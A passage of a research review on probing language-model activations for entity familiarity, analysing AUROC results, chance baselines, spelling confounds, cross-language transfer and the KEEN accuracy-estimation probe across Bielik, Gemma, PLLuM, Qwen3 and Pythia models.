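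Activity concentrated in fewer neurons thus means a high IPR and a low entropy. Brzezinka interprets names the model has learned about as tending to produce more concentrated activity than unfamiliar names. At its best layer, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 for people and 0.99 to 1.00 for cities.

For comparison, Brzezinka also tested the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, which can be computed from the output alone. This scored only about 0.68 to 0.83 on the athletes. Semantic entropy, which here meant sampling five answers and measuring how much their meanings disagree, did about as well (0.71 to 0.83) but took five times as much computation. Much of the information about whether a name is familiar is therefore present in the activations but hard to recover from what the model writes.

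Both measures of spread are nonlinear because they square the activations, so they provide little evidence about whether familiarity lies along a direction. But they help address concerns about overfitting, because a fixed formula is far less likely than a probe to exploit an accidental difference between two lists of names.

Overfitting is still possible, because Brzezinka used the labels to choose the layer and the better of the two measures. The choice of measure matters most in the 11B model, where the IPR reached an AUROC of 0.972 and entropy only 0.896. Brzezinka also capped the top 1% of values, because a few neurons in these models have enormous activations whatever the input, and these can dominate both measures. Of four settings tested on the smallest model, this one gave the best results. With the other three, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. Results for particular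 layers were much more sensitive to the setting. Layer 22 gives the published entropy figure for that model, but capping the top 5% of values instead lowered its AUROC to 0.51. Familiar and unfamiliar names do seem to differ in how activity spreads across neurons, but the location of the best layer is unreliable.

### How high chance alone can score

If a score has nothing to do with the labels, its AUROC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

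$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the sizes of the two groups. With 42 names in each, this is about 0.063, so a single useless score would usually land between 0.44 and 0.56. But the published figures are the best of dozens of layers. Brzezinka also counted separation in either direction, turning an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6. Both choices push the result of pure chance well above 0.5.

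Brzezinka measured how far above 0.5 the best score could rise by chance by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and, for the label-free measures, the choice between IPR and entropy. The test used 10,000 shuffles for the label-free measures and 1,000 for the probe. The average best score was around 0.65. The 95th percentile, used as the threshold for a real signal, was 0.70 to 0.72 for the label-free measures and 0.72 to 0.74 for the probe, depending on the model. No shuffle in any model matched the real result. A score of 0.95 is still well above 0.72, though comparing it with 0.5 would have exaggerated the evidence.

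Testing the chosen layer on held-out names gave similar results, with averages of 0.977 to 0.993 for the probe across the four models and 0.928 to 0.970 for the label-free measures. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. However, shuffling removes every difference between the lists, including spelling, so beating the shuffled baseline doesn't show which difference the probe has found.

### Long names and odd spelling

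An invented name may take more tokens than a famous one, since a tokenizer is more likely to have a single token for a string that is common in its training text. The size of this effect depends on the model. For the preamble of the Polish constitution, the tokenizer of the small Bieliks needs 375 tokens, while the one inherited from Mistral needs 747. Brzezinka therefore calculated how well the token count alone would separate the lists under each tokenizer. The table compares this with the measures taken from activations, for three pairings of the athlete lists:

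| AUROC for athletes | Famous against invented | Famous against obscure | Obscure against invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.990 to 1.000 | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.819 to 0.913 |
| Better of IPR and entropy | 0.946 to 0.984 | 0.971 to 1.000 | 0.699 to 0.824 |
| Token count, 1.5B and 4.5B | 0.681 | 0.694 | 0.515 |
| Token count, 7B and 11B | 0.612 | 0.518 | 0.638 |

Name length partly predicts which athletes are invented, but far too weakly to explain the probe's performance. The comparison between famous and obscure athletes is even more convincing, because their names hardly differ in length under the tokenizer of the two larger models.

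The last column compares obscure athletes with invented ones. The models have presumably learned almost nothing about either group, so a pure measure of familiarity would have an AUROC close to 0.5. The label-free measures score 0.70 to 0.82. Brzezinka treats these scores as an upper bound on what odd spelling and implausible name forms contribute, because faint familiarity with the obscure athletes may account for part of them. If that bound is right, spelling could produce a noticeable part of the separation between famous and invented names, but not an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

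The same bound is much looser for the linear probe, at 0.82 to 0.91. Brzezinka trains a new probe for each pairing, so a probe trained on obscure and invented names can use any spelling clues that exist. The probe for famous and invented names doesn't necessarily rely on those clues, but its score of 0.99 doesn't rule out that it does.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up with a larger set of names, supports this. It trained classifiers on only the spelling of the names. The best one used short sequences of letters and told real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786. Probes on the activations of four models reached 0.859 to 0.934 on the same kind of comparison. The probes' advantage is modest, which suggests that anyone reporting a probe for invented names should include a spelling baseline.

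*Contrastive Projection* (2026) runs a different kind of check on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The experiment paired famous scientists with invented people, such as "Halvard Kessler", whose names have the same number of tokens. It took the activation vectors at a token that follows both names and translated the difference between them into vocabulary items. The items on the famous side were facts about the scientists, such as alternating current for Tesla, radioactivity for Curie and gravity for Newton, while those on the invented side were only name fragments and junk. The experiment used only a few, extremely famous scientists, but facts like these can't come from the spelling of a name.

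Famous and obscure people could also differ in ways unrelated to name length or whether the person is invented. For instance, famous athletes may have rarer surnames than obscure ones or come from different decades. To explain an AUROC of 0.998, such a difference would have to hold for nearly every name on the lists, which seems unlikely.

### From athletes to writers, and from people to cities

A probe that detects familiarity in general should work on kinds of names it was not trained on. Brzezinka trained a probe on each domain and applied it unchanged to the others. Among athletes, writers and musicians, the AUROC was between 0.985 and 0.998 in all four models. A direction learned from athletes works almost as well for writers as one learned from writers, so the models appear to encode familiarity with people in much the same way across these three professions.

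Transfer was worse when cities were involved, except in the smallest model. The weakest results came from probes trained on cities, which scored 0.637 on athletes in the 7B model and 0.652 on musicians in the 11B model. But cities were also the only domain where the prompt asked "What is" instead of "Who is", and this difference could have affected the activations at the last prompt token, which comes after the whole question.

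To separate the two explanations, Brzezinka put writers and cities into the same neutral question, "Co wiesz o ...?" ("What do you know about ...?"). Probes trained on writers then scored 0.999 or 1.000 on cities in every model, so the change in wording had caused their earlier drop. The shared question only partly reversed the drop for probes trained on cities, which scored 0.978 on writers in the 1.5B model, 0.918 in the 4.5B, 0.825 in the 7B and 0.816 in the 11B. Brzezinka suggests that vectors for cities may be more tightly clustered, so that a boundary fitted to them generalises poorly, but has not tested this.

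A drop in AUROC means that the new wording changes how names rank along the probe's direction. If it raised or lowered every city's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. So even a very good probe for "Who is X?" may be unreliable on a question phrased another way, at least at the last prompt token.

### Familiar names, wrong answers

A model can recognise a name and still get the person's life wrong. To measure this, Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge them under a strict standard and a more lenient one. The table gives the number of famous athletes, out of 42, who passed:

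| Model | Probe AUROC, famous against invented | All five answers correct (strict) | All five correct (lenient) | At least three correct (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.990 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.997 | 19 | 33 | 41 |

The smallest model's activations separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. But under the strict standard, which requires five correct answers out of five, that model gets no famous athletes right, while the 11B model gets 19 right. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and reliability are distinct and improve at different rates as models grow.

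They are clearly distinct, but it is less certain that they develop on different schedules. The probe's AUROC starts at 0.991 and can't rise above 1, so it could hardly show improvement even if the larger models separated known from unknown people much better. A test that included people of intermediate fame would leave room for improvement, and Brzezinka's follow-up includes one. The growth in reliability also partly reflects a change of model, since the biggest relative jump, from 2 to 10, is between a descendant of Qwen and a descendant of Mistral. Within each pair the larger model does better, so size, or something that comes with it, probably matters.

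The counts also depend on the judge. The strict judge marked an answer wrong whenever its verdict couldn't be parsed, and a 64-token limit cut some answers off mid-sentence. Both make the strict counts too low, which is one reason to look at the lenient columns as well. Anthropic's Claude models did all the judging in the study, so a shared gap in their knowledge of Polish sport could affect all the counts. Brzezinka read 615 of the lenient verdicts and found one clear mistake. In the follow-up, Brzezinka had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rejudge 960 of the new answers, and the two judges agreed on about 90% of them. This agreement is high enough to trust a rise from 0 to 19, but not a difference of two or three athletes.

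If the probe measured reliability as well as familiarity, it should also separate the famous athletes the model answers correctly about from those it gets wrong. Brzezinka trained new probes to test this, with three different pass marks (three, four or five correct answers out of five, under the lenient standard). Eight of the twelve combinations of model and pass mark had at least eight athletes in each group. Across those eight, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 with no clear pattern. In the 7B model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.90 when the pass mark fell from five to four. In the 1.5B model, the most evenly balanced comparison (23 wrong, 19 right) gave the lowest score, 0.58, which was worse than a single random shuffle of the labels. The best layer varied between layer 2 and layer 50.

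The highest score, 0.93, comes from the 11B model, with nine athletes wrong and 33 right, and the second highest, 0.90, comes from the 7B model, with 12 wrong and 30 right. Chance scores vary much more in groups this small. By the formula above, the standard deviation is about 0.11 for nine against 33 and 0.10 for 12 against 30, compared with 0.063 for 42 against 42. If the gap between chance and the floor of about 0.73 grows in proportion, the floor rises to roughly 0.90 and 0.86. Both results exceed these rough floors by only 0.03 to 0.04, and they are the best two of eight attempts. Brzezinka calls the 11B result suggestive, and it's hard to claim more than that. The study doesn't rule out such a signal either, because 42 names are too few to detect a modest one.

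The question may be part of the problem, because "Who is X?" doesn't specify how much detail to give. Adding a title and a year to "a Polish footballer" makes an error more likely. Whether an answer counts as correct therefore depends on how much detail the model gives as well as on what it has learned, and the name alone may not determine the amount of detail. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models, but that test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. Nearly every answer about those athletes is wrong, so detecting these errors is again largely a matter of detecting whether the name is familiar.

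### The same names in Gemma 4

Brzezinka reran the whole procedure on two models from another family to see whether the results were peculiar to Bielik. Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers and about 4.5 billion effective parameters (8 billion with its large embedding tables), and Gemma 4 12B has 48 layers. Google DeepMind trained both on text in more than 140 languages, with no special attention to Polish. The names, questions and judges stayed the same. These are averages over all four domains, so cities make up a quarter of each figure:

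| Average AUROC | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous against invented, probe | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Famous against invented, better of IPR and entropy | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Famous against obscure, probe | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Famous against obscure, better of IPR and entropy | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probe moved to another domain, famous against invented | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The separation is weaker in Gemma than in Bielik, and most of it grows with model size. It is weakest for the groups Gemma has probably learned least about. The label-free measures reached 0.92 to 1.00 for writers and cities, about as good as in Bielik, but only 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians, whose fame is more local to Poland. As noted in the discussion of labels, the two Gemmas gave fully correct answers about only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes. If a model has learned little about many of these athletes, a measure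 of familiarity should fail to separate them from invented people, whereas a measure of odd spelling should not do worse in Gemma than in Bielik. The pattern is good evidence that the signal follows what a model has learned.

In the smaller Gemma, the probe separates famous names from obscure ones (0.94) better than from invented ones (0.85). Some famous people may be unfamiliar to Gemma, but that should lower both scores about equally, so it doesn't explain the gap. The invented names may look more like the famous ones. "Roman Lewandowicz" shares most of its letters with Robert Lewandowski, and a model that has learned Lewandowski's name imprecisely might represent the two similarly. The obscure names may also differ from the famous ones in some way other than familiarity. Brzezinka regards the comparison with obscure names as the main one for Gemma because it doesn't involve invented strings,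 but the unexplained gap is a reason to treat the 0.94 with caution.

Two models are also too few to establish a trend with model size, and the probe that separates famous from obscure names shows no such trend. Brzezinka is the sole author of both this study and the follow-up, and both use the same basic pipeline, so an independent replication would be more informative than running the same code on another family of models.

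### Who declines to answer

The Bielik models almost never admitted that they didn't know someone. The four models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, of which 1,680 concerned obscure or invented people. Claude Haiku 4.5 went through all of them and found two refusals, both from the 11B model, and one hedged answer. The rest were plain assertions, including career summaries for people who don't exist. In the follow-up's larger set, Brzezinka counted no refusals in 1,600 answers from Bielik 11B.

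The instruction to answer in one sentence may discourage a model from declining, but Gemma 4 12B often declined under the same instruction. It refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. The smaller Gemma did not refuse all five times for anyone. So a model can have a strong internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still invent an answer, and what it does with an unfamiliar name seems to depend mostly on how its developers trained it to respond. These counts can't show whether the signal causes the refusals, but steering experiments could test that.

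The refusals also cast some doubt on Gemma's reliability figures. In the follow-up, the strict judge scored most of Gemma's refusals as factually correct, presumably because a refusal contains no false statement. If the judge did the same in the original study, Gemma 4 12B may have declined to describe some of the 7 famous athletes it was scored as describing "fully correctly".

Refusal also depends on more than familiarity. In the follow-up, Gemma 4 12B declined to answer in 52% to 64% of its responses about real athletes, writers and musicians, but in only 3% of its responses about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to whatever the model encodes about the name.

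## Degrees of fame and changes of language

Most experiments so far compare people at opposite extremes of fame, such as Robert Lewandowski and a footballer who doesn't exist. A probe could do equally well on these whether the model's encoding is binary, separating people it has learned about from everyone else, or graded, with a second-division goalkeeper somewhere in the middle. Brzezinka's follow-up study includes people at every level of fame, so it may be able to distinguish the two.

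### Ten tiers of popularity

Brzezinka collected the names of Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities that have articles in the Polish Wikipedia, and ranked each group by page views over 12 months. The study uses 300 real names per group, 30 from each of ten popularity tiers, plus 60 invented ones, for 1,440 in all. The invented names have about as many tokens as the real ones. Token count alone separates real from invented names with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57 under the Bielik tokenizers, so name length is less of a concern than in the first study.

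Twelve chat models from four families read these names in the same one-sentence Polish questions as before. Bielik and PLLuM are adapted to Polish. The two larger PLLuM models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B trained further on Polish text. Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are multilingual models with no special focus on Polish.

The probe again reads the residual stream at the last prompt token, at the layer that does best in cross-validation. For athletes, the best layers in Bielik and Gemma 4 12B are about 64% to 71% of the way through the model. Brzezinka trained each probe to separate the three most popular tiers from the invented names, then used it to score all the real names. The main result is Spearman's ρ, the correlation between a name's rank by probe score and its rank by page views. It is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Brzezinka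 did not train the probe to distinguish real names from each other, but acknowledges that using only popular names as the real examples may have biased it towards popularity.

### A slope in two families and almost none in the others

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Probe score and page views (ρ) | Better of IPR and entropy and page views (ρ) | Real against invented, largest model (probe AUROC) |
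|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5, 4.5, 7, 11 | 0.351, 0.431, 0.441, 0.567 | 0.367, 0.434, 0.405, 0.381 | 0.934 |
| PLLuM | 4, 8, 12 | 0.294, 0.359, 0.277 | −0.002, 0.280, 0.273 | 0.903 |
| Gemma 4 | 4, 12 | 0.093, 0.092 | 0.111, 0.189 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 14 | 0.076, −0.005, 0.111 | 0.039, 0.164, 0.130 | 0.859 |

The correlations average over all four groups of names, so a quarter of each figure is about cities.

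Size helps within Bielik, but it isn't the main factor, since the smallest Bielik has a steeper slope than a Qwen3 model nine times as large. On average, the probe's ρ is 0.315 higher in the Polish-adapted models than in the others. Of the 792 possible ways to assign the label "Polish-adapted" among the twelve models, only one produces a gap that large. This count overstates the strength of the result, because models in one family share training data and tokenizers. Brzezinka considers the effective sample closer to four than to twelve.

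The last column is harder to interpret. Probes on Gemma and Qwen3 separate real names from invented ones fairly well but barely rank the real names by popularity. I would not count this as evidence of a switch that turns on for familiar names. Qwen3 14B gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real people and cities. If it has learned so little about them, such a switch should be off for most of the real names too, and the probe should struggle to tell them from invented ones. The model may recognise many names without having learned usable facts about them. The probe may also be detecting spelling, which was enough on its own to separate these names fairly well. That would produce the same flat curve, because an obscure writer's name looks as real as a famous one's.

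### How switches can add up to a slope

The rising curves in Bielik aren't proof of a scale either, because each point averages over many names. Suppose every name is simply on or off, and the share that is on climbs steadily from 0% at the bottom of the popularity ranking to 100% at the top. No name is ever half known, but the averages form a smooth slope. If $u$ is a name's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1, and the switch $z$ is on with probability $u$, the correlation is

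$$\rho = \frac{E[uz] - E[u]\,E[z]}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_z} = \frac{\tfrac13 - \tfrac14}{\sqrt{\tfrac1{12}}\cdot\tfrac12} = \frac{1}{\sqrt3} \approx 0.58$$

The highest value in the table is 0.567, for Bielik 11B. The close match is a coincidence, but it means a set of pure switches could produce a correlation as high as any Brzezinka found with these names.

The spread of scores within a tier would be more informative. If recognition works like a switch, the scores in a middle tier should form two clumps, one high and one low, and more fame should move names from the low clump to the high one. If it works like a scale, the scores should form a single clump that shifts upwards with fame. This would be easy to check because the names and code are public.

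A pilot on the first study's 336 real names is weak evidence for a scale. The correlation averaged 0.75, but the names were either famous or obscure, and a perfect switch between two equal groups would already give 0.87. The better evidence is that the correlation persisted among the famous names alone, where most switches should already be on, at least in Bielik, though Brzezinka gives no figure for this.

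### The same model before and after Polish training

Brzezinka also tested the models that the two larger PLLuM models were built from. The probe's ρ rises from 0.102 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.277 in the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.193 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.359. The names, tokenizer, architecture and number of parameters are the same within each pair, so none of these can explain the increase.

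This is the study's best evidence that the slope depends on the text a model was trained on. The PLLuM models also went through their own instruction tuning, so the extra Polish text isn't the only difference. The comparison also can't separate the effect of more mentions of Polish writers from the effect of more facts about them, since continued training on Polish adds both.

### Polish names in English questions

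Brzezinka tested whether the probe depends on the language of the question by asking about the names from the first study in English ("Who is ...?") instead of Polish ("Kim jest ...?"). Across six models (the four Bieliks and the two Gemmas), a probe trained in one language and applied to the other kept 96% to 101% of its AUROC for separating famous names from invented ones, and 92% to 100% for separating famous names from obscure ones.

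These figures are somewhat inflated, because the probe was trained on the same names in the other language. On new names, it kept 98% to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in Gemma. Gemma's readout therefore seems to depend more on the language of the question, or to generalise less well when both the language and the names change.

English questions did not improve Gemma's results within a language either. Its average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.034 lower than with Polish questions. Gemma's weaker separation of Polish names is therefore unlikely to come from trouble understanding Polish.

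The names kept their Polish spelling, and each language had one wording. A harder test would also change the name, for example from Mikołaj Kopernik to Nicolaus Copernicus, to see whether a model that has learned about the astronomer in one language also represents him as known in the other.

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) translated whole questions that were not specifically about people. Their probes, applied at the last token of the question, separate questions with a true premise ("When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?") from questions with a false one ("When did Google release ChatGPT?"). Probes transferred best between languages in the middle and upper-middle layers. At the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the 19th of 28, the accuracy of a probe trained on English still fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer.

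Adding one constant vector to every activation in the target language removed much of the loss between languages. A constant offset between languages shifts all of a probe's scores by the same amount, which can lower accuracy at a fixed threshold but not AUROC. This may partly explain why Brzezinka, who measures AUROC, finds so little loss. A probe that classifies by threshold would probably need a separate threshold for each language.

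### Invented people in Pythia

Researchers usually can't check whether a name occurs in a model's training data, but they can for the Pythia models, because their training text, the Pile, is public and searchable. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) probed Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They took facts from Wikipedia and had another language model replace each subject with an invented one of similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name for the cyclist Allan Peiper. Two of their four datasets are about people. One has 918 samples on places of birth and death, and the other has 1,590 on musical genres and playing positions.

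The probe reads the last name token and predicts whether the name is real or invented. It generally exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 on models with more than 2 billion parameters, and it did best at layers just before the middle. The best single latents in Gemma 2 2B peaked at a similar depth. Of the four sets, the one on birth and death gave the weakest results. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that this is because its invented names appeared in the Pile more often than those in the other sets. A common first name combined with a common surname will often match a real person, so the model may have read some of the names labelled "invented".

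The paper reports no spelling baseline, and one language model generated all the invented names, so a probe could learn that model's naming habits. In samples from each relation, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in the training split, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. The researchers used these counts only to check their labels. Plotting the probe's score against such counts would test directly whether the score follows training frequency.

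A second probe uses the token just before the answer to predict how specific the answer will be. For Peiper's birthplace, "Victoria" is specific and "a region in Australia" is generic. The labels come from another language model, which agreed with human annotators on specificity 87.4% of the time. On the birth and death questions, the probe performs at chance in the early layers, improves strongly with depth, and does better in the 12B model than in the 1.4B one. It predicts a property of the coming answer rather than whether the person is known, and the models overwhelmingly named specific places even for invented people.

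### Mentions, facts or spelling

If there is a scale, it could track how often a name occurred in training, how many facts the model learned about the person, or how common the spelling is. These usually rise together, so they are hard to separate.

Page views are a poor substitute for counting mentions. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo 3 models. Mentions and page views had a rank correlation of 0.820 across 400 people, but these were the 200 most and 200 least mentioned people from a larger pool, and the correlation within the least mentioned half was 0.003. If Polish page views behave similarly, the order of Brzezinka's lower tiers may have little to do with how often the names appeared in a model's training data, and even a probe that tracked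 mentions perfectly would then show no trend across those tiers.

Some evidence suggests that an entity's frequency affects its activations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites earlier work in which more frequent entities had longer activation vectors. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the middle-layer vector at a name's last token is enough to reproduce the whole name when the name is frequent, but not when it is rarer. A probe could detect either difference.

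Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, predicted frequencies indirectly from a model's internals. For a relation such as "person's mother", they fitted one linear map from the vector for the child to the vector from which the model predicts the mother's name. They then estimated how often the answer occurs in the training data from measures of how well the map works. A regression fitted on OLMo 7B and applied to GPT-J gave estimates within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used only the model's output probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the child was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method also doesn't measure how familiar the *subject* is, which is what familiarity probes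 are designed to detect.

Frequency also affects behaviour early in training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models compare pairs of entities, such as two people by year of birth. At the earliest public checkpoint of OLMo 2 32B, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 of 18 versions of the task. They leave the question of whether any internal representation tracks frequency to future work.

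The cleanest separation of familiarity from spelling comes from Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*. They replaced the names of 16,000 historical figures with random strings such as "sjdhf" and trained Llama 3.2 1B on four questions and answers about each person. The model trained on six groups of people, one after another. Afterwards, the groups' average activations lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe told the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy on people it had not been fitted on. The direction from never-seen to seen names also put the groups in the right order, so a probe for "known" may be picking up part of a signal that also encodes training order.

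Both recency and the amount of exposure move a group along this line. Training on an early group again moved it to the "most recent" end, and training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further in the same direction. Spelling can't explain this, because the strings are random and probes on the model before this training scored 50%. The number of facts in the training data can't explain it either, because it was the same for everyone.

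The number of facts the model *remembers* is harder to rule out as an explanation, since it may have forgotten more about the early groups. But after 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, when it should remember them about equally well, a probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. The main caveat is that this result comes from fine-tuning small models on random strings, and ordinary pretraining may leave a different trace.

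An extension of this experiment could separate the effect of mentions from that of facts. Some invented people would get one fact repeated twenty times, and others would get twenty facts stated once each. Krasheninnikov and colleagues came close to this when they replaced five passes over four examples per person with a single pass over twenty, and the probe did equally well. But their data has only six attributes per person, so the twenty examples were mostly rewordings. Real data also includes suitable cases, such as a footballer whose name appears on hundreds of team sheets but whose life nobody has written about. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how many documents state that fact. If so, the model should know little about this player, and a high probe score for the name would suggest that the probe responds to mentions.

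One way to test the effect of spelling is to compare two names for the same person. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) assembled 15,888 pairs of names for entities of all types, including the DJ David Guetta and his pseudonym Jack Back. In Pythia 12B, correct answers correlated with total mentions of an entity under all its names, controlling for how often the particular name occurs (0.142). The correlation with the particular name's frequency, controlling for total mentions, was weaker (0.074). Both effects are small, and they concern answers rather than activations. Running a familiarity probe on the same pairs would show whether Guetta's fame raises the score for "Jack Back". Invented names also need to look ordinary. For a study of matching names across scripts, *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) made up 600 people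 by recombining parts of attested Marathi names, a method that would also suit familiarity probes.

### Two people with one name

A name can also belong to several people. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) includes five cases from the history of the Mongol world in which two different people have exactly the same name. Given only the names, none of the five models tested got any of these cases right. They had little chance of doing better, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two people.

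The same limit applies to probes. If the words up to the end of the name are identical, the activations at the last name token are identical too, so a probe there will give a little-known Michael Jordan the same score as the basketball player. The questions in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* avoid this by describing the person, as in "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs".

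Such a clause can't affect the activations at the name's last token if it comes after the name, so it would have to come first, or the probe would have to read a later token. Both candidates in Sakata and colleagues' Obama example are famous. None of these studies tests the harder case, in which the context points to an unknown person with a famous name and the familiarity score should fall.

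## Predicting the share of correct answers from the name alone

Most probes so far learn to separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but the Bielik results suggest that a model can recognise a famous athlete and still get the details wrong. A probe can also learn from the model's answers to estimate the share of questions about a person that the model will get right. Gottesman and Geva (2024) introduced this task in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They tested their probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama. All four are old and much weaker than current models.

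### What the probe has to predict

The target is a model's average accuracy on $n$ questions about one subject $s$:

$$y^{(s)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

Here $a_i$ is the correct answer to question $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for Washington is 0.67.

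The data cover 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a question set built from Wikidata, with an average of five or six questions each. Only about a third of the subjects seem to be people. The questions cover the occupation of 1,092 subjects and the birthplace of 977, but also the director of 1,196, which must be films or programmes. Gottesman and Geva don't report a separate result for people on these questions.

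The share of correct answers is also a rough measure of what a model has learned about someone. Pythia 12B scores 0.55 on the US senator Rand Paul and 0.67 on the much less famous Ghanaian politician Amin Amidu Sulemana, though it has almost certainly learned more about Paul. Some of the questions (occupation, citizenship, native language) are easy to guess from a name, and the mix of questions differs from person to person. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* warns that closed questions can also miss what a model has learned.

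The questions may also contain a mistake. The published template for place of death, which applies to 343 subjects, asks where the person was born. If the experiment used the same wording, a model that gave the correct birthplace would usually have been marked wrong.

### From a name to a score

The prompt is "This document describes [name]". The opening words keep the name out of the first position, where activations often have unusual values unrelated to the subject. Nothing follows the name, so the final token of the name is also the final token of the prompt.

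KEEN takes the residual stream at that token from three neighbouring layers, centred three quarters of the way up a model with $L$ layers:

$$\ell \in \left\{\tfrac{3}{4}L - 1,\; \tfrac{3}{4}L,\; \tfrac{3}{4}L + 1\right\}$$

In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 23, 24 and 25. Some entries of the vector vary over a much wider range than others, so the method rescales each entry $j$ at each layer to run from 0 to 1 across a set of subjects, and then averages the three layers:

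$$\hat{h}_{\ell,j} = \frac{h_{\ell,j} - \min_j}{\max_j - \min_j}, \qquad z_j = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell} \hat{h}_{\ell,j}$$

The minimum and maximum are the entry's lowest and highest values at that layer across all subjects in the set. Suppose one entry has the values 1, 3 and 2 for some name at the three layers, and the ranges across subjects are −1 to 3, −1 to 7 and 0 to 8. The rescaled values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which average about 0.42. Doing this for every entry gives a vector $z$ of the same length as the original.

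The probe is a weighted sum of $z$ passed through a sigmoid, and training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise the squared error:

$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z), \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_s \left(y^{(s)} - f(z^{(s)})\right)^2$$

If the probe gives Washington 0.5 and the true share is 0.67, the error adds about 0.03 to the loss. For Llama 2 7B, the probe has 4,096 weights but was trained on only 2,223 subjects, so a close fit to the training data is weak evidence that it will predict well for other subjects. Gottesman and Geva used another 555 subjects to choose the settings and 694 more to test the result.

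Without the sigmoid, the weighted sum produced scores that clustered around 0.5 and failed to capture the signal. This probably reflects the training procedure more than how the model encodes the information, because the sigmoid is nearly linear between 0.2 and 0.8, where many of the predictions fall. The sigmoid also preserves the order of the scores, so KEEN still ranks names along one fixed direction.

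### Why three quarters of the depth is not a finding

Gottesman and Geva chose the layers in advance, because earlier tracing studies had suggested that models often extract a subject's attributes in the upper-middle layers. KEEN therefore doesn't show where the signal begins. In an appendix, they compare a few alternatives in two models:

| Layers read | Pythia 12B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.50 | 0.45 |
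| One upper-middle layer | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Three around three quarters of the depth | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Five upper-middle layers | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Last three | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The figures are correlations between the probe's score and the model's accuracy. They change little from the upper-middle layers to the top, and the comparison leaves out the middle layers. Srinivas and colleagues found that real and invented names separate best just before the middle of Pythia, and these results don't contradict that.

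The correlations in the first row are surprisingly high. Three layers are less than a tenth of the model's depth, so it can hardly have retrieved many facts about the subject by then. Yet the squared correlations are 50–60% of those for the standard layers. A good part of KEEN's success may therefore come from cruder clues, such as the language of a name or whether it looks like a film title.

### How well the scores predict accuracy

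These are the correlations with accuracy on the 694 test subjects:

| Predictor | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6B | Pythia 12B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Last layer's MLP output | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Last layer's attention output | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
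| KEEN, 50 vocabulary items | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
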